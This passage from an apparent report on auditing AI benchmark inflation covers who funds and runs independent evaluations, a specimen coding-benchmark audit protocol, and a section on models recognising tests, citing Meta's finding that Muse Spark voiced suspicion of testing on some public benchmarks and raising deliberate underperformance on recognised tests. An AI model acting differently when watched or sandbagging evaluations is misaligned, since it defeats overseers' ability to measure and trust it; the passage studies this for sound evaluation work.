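The federal NAEP exam avoids much of this pressure because it does not score individual schools. An AI audit could publish only the average for all developers, or separate averages for open and closed models, so that no company could advertise its own result. But one company would affect the audit average more than one school affects NAEP's. A state's NAEP sample includes about 100 schools, so one school barely changes the average. If an audit averaged five developers, a company that raised its own audit gain by 10 points through preparation would raise the average by 2.

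Group averages also don't show whether a particular model's score is inflated, which is what buyers most want to know. Publishing each model's results by name after a delay is a reasonable compromise. Once a developer has replaced a model, a good audit score will do little to sell it but will still help measure progress. However, the results will come too late for people who had to choose between models at launch.

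### Who runs the audit and who pays

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, money and access. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue their work over time.

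The researchers studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources to run them never achieved more than partial independence. This matters for audits that run on free credits from a developer, since the developer can withdraw them. The researchers consider a grant more secure if nobody can take it back during the funded period.

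The AI Evaluator Forum published a set of minimum conditions, called AEF-1, in December 2025. Its founders include RAND and METR, a research group that tests AI systems. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- access to the model that at least lets them ask it whatever they choose
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results
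- openness about how they reached their conclusions

According to Dave and colleagues, AEF-1 also covers payment that depends on the outcome and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest. The European AI Office has endorsed its main provisions. These conditions protect auditors from pressure but do not make an audit accurate, because a fully independent evaluator can still compare two tests of unequal difficulty.

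AEF-1 does not specify where the money should come from. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* favours non-profit auditors with a mix of company, government and charitable funding. No auditor would depend on a single funder, and companies would have no seats on auditors' boards. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

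If AI companies pay for audits through a common fund, each company's payment is less closely tied to its own result. The companies still share an interest in hearing that progress is real, though, and could stop contributing after an unwelcome report. Committing to several years of funding before the first round would reduce this risk. Government funding avoids it but exposes the auditor to changes in budgets and policy.

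### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently on a test that it recognises, even if the questions are secret and the auditor is independent. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) examined how often Muse Spark wrote in its reasoning that it might be facing a test. The average was 17.6% on public tests and 1.0% on internal tests that Meta had not discussed publicly.

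Meta suggests that the model had learned about the public tests from its training data, or that the internal scenarios seemed more realistic. The public and internal tests also covered different subjects. The highest rates, nearly 36%, came from two versions of DeceptionBench, which puts models in situations where they might lie. Without those two, the public average falls to 8.6%, and subject matter may explain some of the remaining difference.

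On three public tests, the model's results differed significantly depending on whether it had voiced suspicion. AbstentionBench asks questions that a model should decline to answer for lack of information, the CharXiv test asks about images that are missing, and IHEval gives conflicting instructions. The last column estimates how far the overall result would improve if suspicion caused the whole difference:

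| Test and measure | Answers with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without | Effect on overall result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AbstentionBench, correct refusals | 8.5% | 82% | 57% | about 2 points |
| CharXiv, invented answers | 7.0% | 14% | 32% | about 1 point |
| IHEval, score | 6.8% | 87% | 82% | 0.3 points |

Suspicion of being tested may not be the cause, because an obvious trick question is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to handle correctly. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

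These tests measured behaviour, such as honesty and following instructions. Noticing that it is in a benchmark may help a model less when it is answering a mathematics problem. Meta found almost no stated awareness of being tested on its internal tests of dangerous capabilities.

A model that recognises the headline benchmark may answer more carefully, which raises the headline score and widens the level gap. Students' low effort on an audit also widens that gap, by lowering the audit score. If that effort stays equally low over time, its effect largely cancels out of the gain gap. The effect of recognition may not, because newer models may have been trained on more text about the benchmark than older ones.

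Suppose a newer model scores 2 points higher on the headline benchmark because it recognises that it is being tested, while the older model gets no such boost. If the headline gain is 20 points, the inflated share of that gain rises by 10 percentage points. Those 2 points are real inflation if the newer model is less careful in ordinary use, but an auditor would be wrong to attribute them to leaked answers. Recognition could also hide inflation if a model deliberately did worse when it recognised a test.

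An AI auditor can limit the problem by putting public and private questions in the same format and mixing them in random order, as self-monitoring assessments do in schools. A model could then tell which questions were public only from its knowledge of particular questions. The auditor should also report how often the model expresses suspicion on each set.

### A specimen protocol for a coding benchmark

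Suppose auditors are preparing a new benchmark in which AI agents change existing open-source programs in response to written requests. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, but large enough to show what such an audit would involve.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Domain | Making requested changes to open-source programs in five programming languages |
| Questions | 1,800 tasks written to one recipe, then divided at random into 500 public tasks and 1,300 secret ones |
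| Checking | An engineer solves each task from the request alone, and the hidden tests must accept the solution |
| Secret batches | 500 tasks in the first round; 400 new tasks and 100 repeated ones in each of two later rounds |
| Controls | Five archived open-weight models, all older than the benchmark, which take every batch |
| Models | Each developer's latest general release and an earlier model from before the benchmark, chosen by the auditors |
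| Conditions | One harness, no internet access, equal limits on time and reasoning, and four attempts at each task |
| Schedule | One round before publication, then rounds 12 and 24 months later |

The repeated tasks break the rule that each task is used only once, so each appears in only two rounds. If newer models improve much more on them than on the new tasks, the auditors drop them and rely on the archived models to link the rounds. They do the same when a developer has withdrawn its older model.

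A random split can miss the effect of practice on similar tasks, so the auditors add 200 tasks from companies' unpublished code, with each request spread over a conversation. These tasks test the same skill in a different form, but they may be easier or harder than the original ones. The auditors therefore use the archived models to estimate how scores on the two kinds of task normally relate, and report any excess over that estimate separately from the inflated share.

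Suppose the second round gives these results for one developer:

| | Public tasks | Secret tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older model, from before the benchmark | 55% | 54% |
| Newer model | 75% | 68% |
| Gain | 20 points | 14 points |

The gain gap is 6 points, and the inflated share is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. With one attempt per task and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points. The 95% range is therefore about 0 to 12 points for the gap and about 0% to 60% for the inflated share. Four attempts per task would narrow these ranges somewhat but would not remove the uncertainty due to which tasks happened to end up in each set.

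Each set would need more than 2,000 tasks to detect a gap of 4 points reliably. Even the smaller plan's 1,800 tasks would occupy ten people for about a year if each task took 11 hours to write and check, as GIM's questions did. An audit on this scale is better suited to estimating average inflation across several developers than to judging one of them. Averaging reduces the error by less than it would if each developer's models took different tasks, because an unlucky division of the tasks affects every developer's result.

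Before the first round, the auditors publish their analysis plan and a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret tasks, so that anyone can later confirm the tasks did not change. In the plan, they designate the gap in percentage points as the main result and the gap in log-odds as a check. If the range for either gap includes zero, the auditors report no clear evidence of inflation, along with the largest inflated share the results do not rule out.

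The auditors publish the average across developers within two months of each round, whatever the result. When a developer replaces the tested model, the auditors publish its named results, listed alphabetically and without a ranking. During the audit, outside engineers inspect a random sample of 100 secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement. After the third round, the auditors release all the tasks, the scoring code and every model's result on every task.
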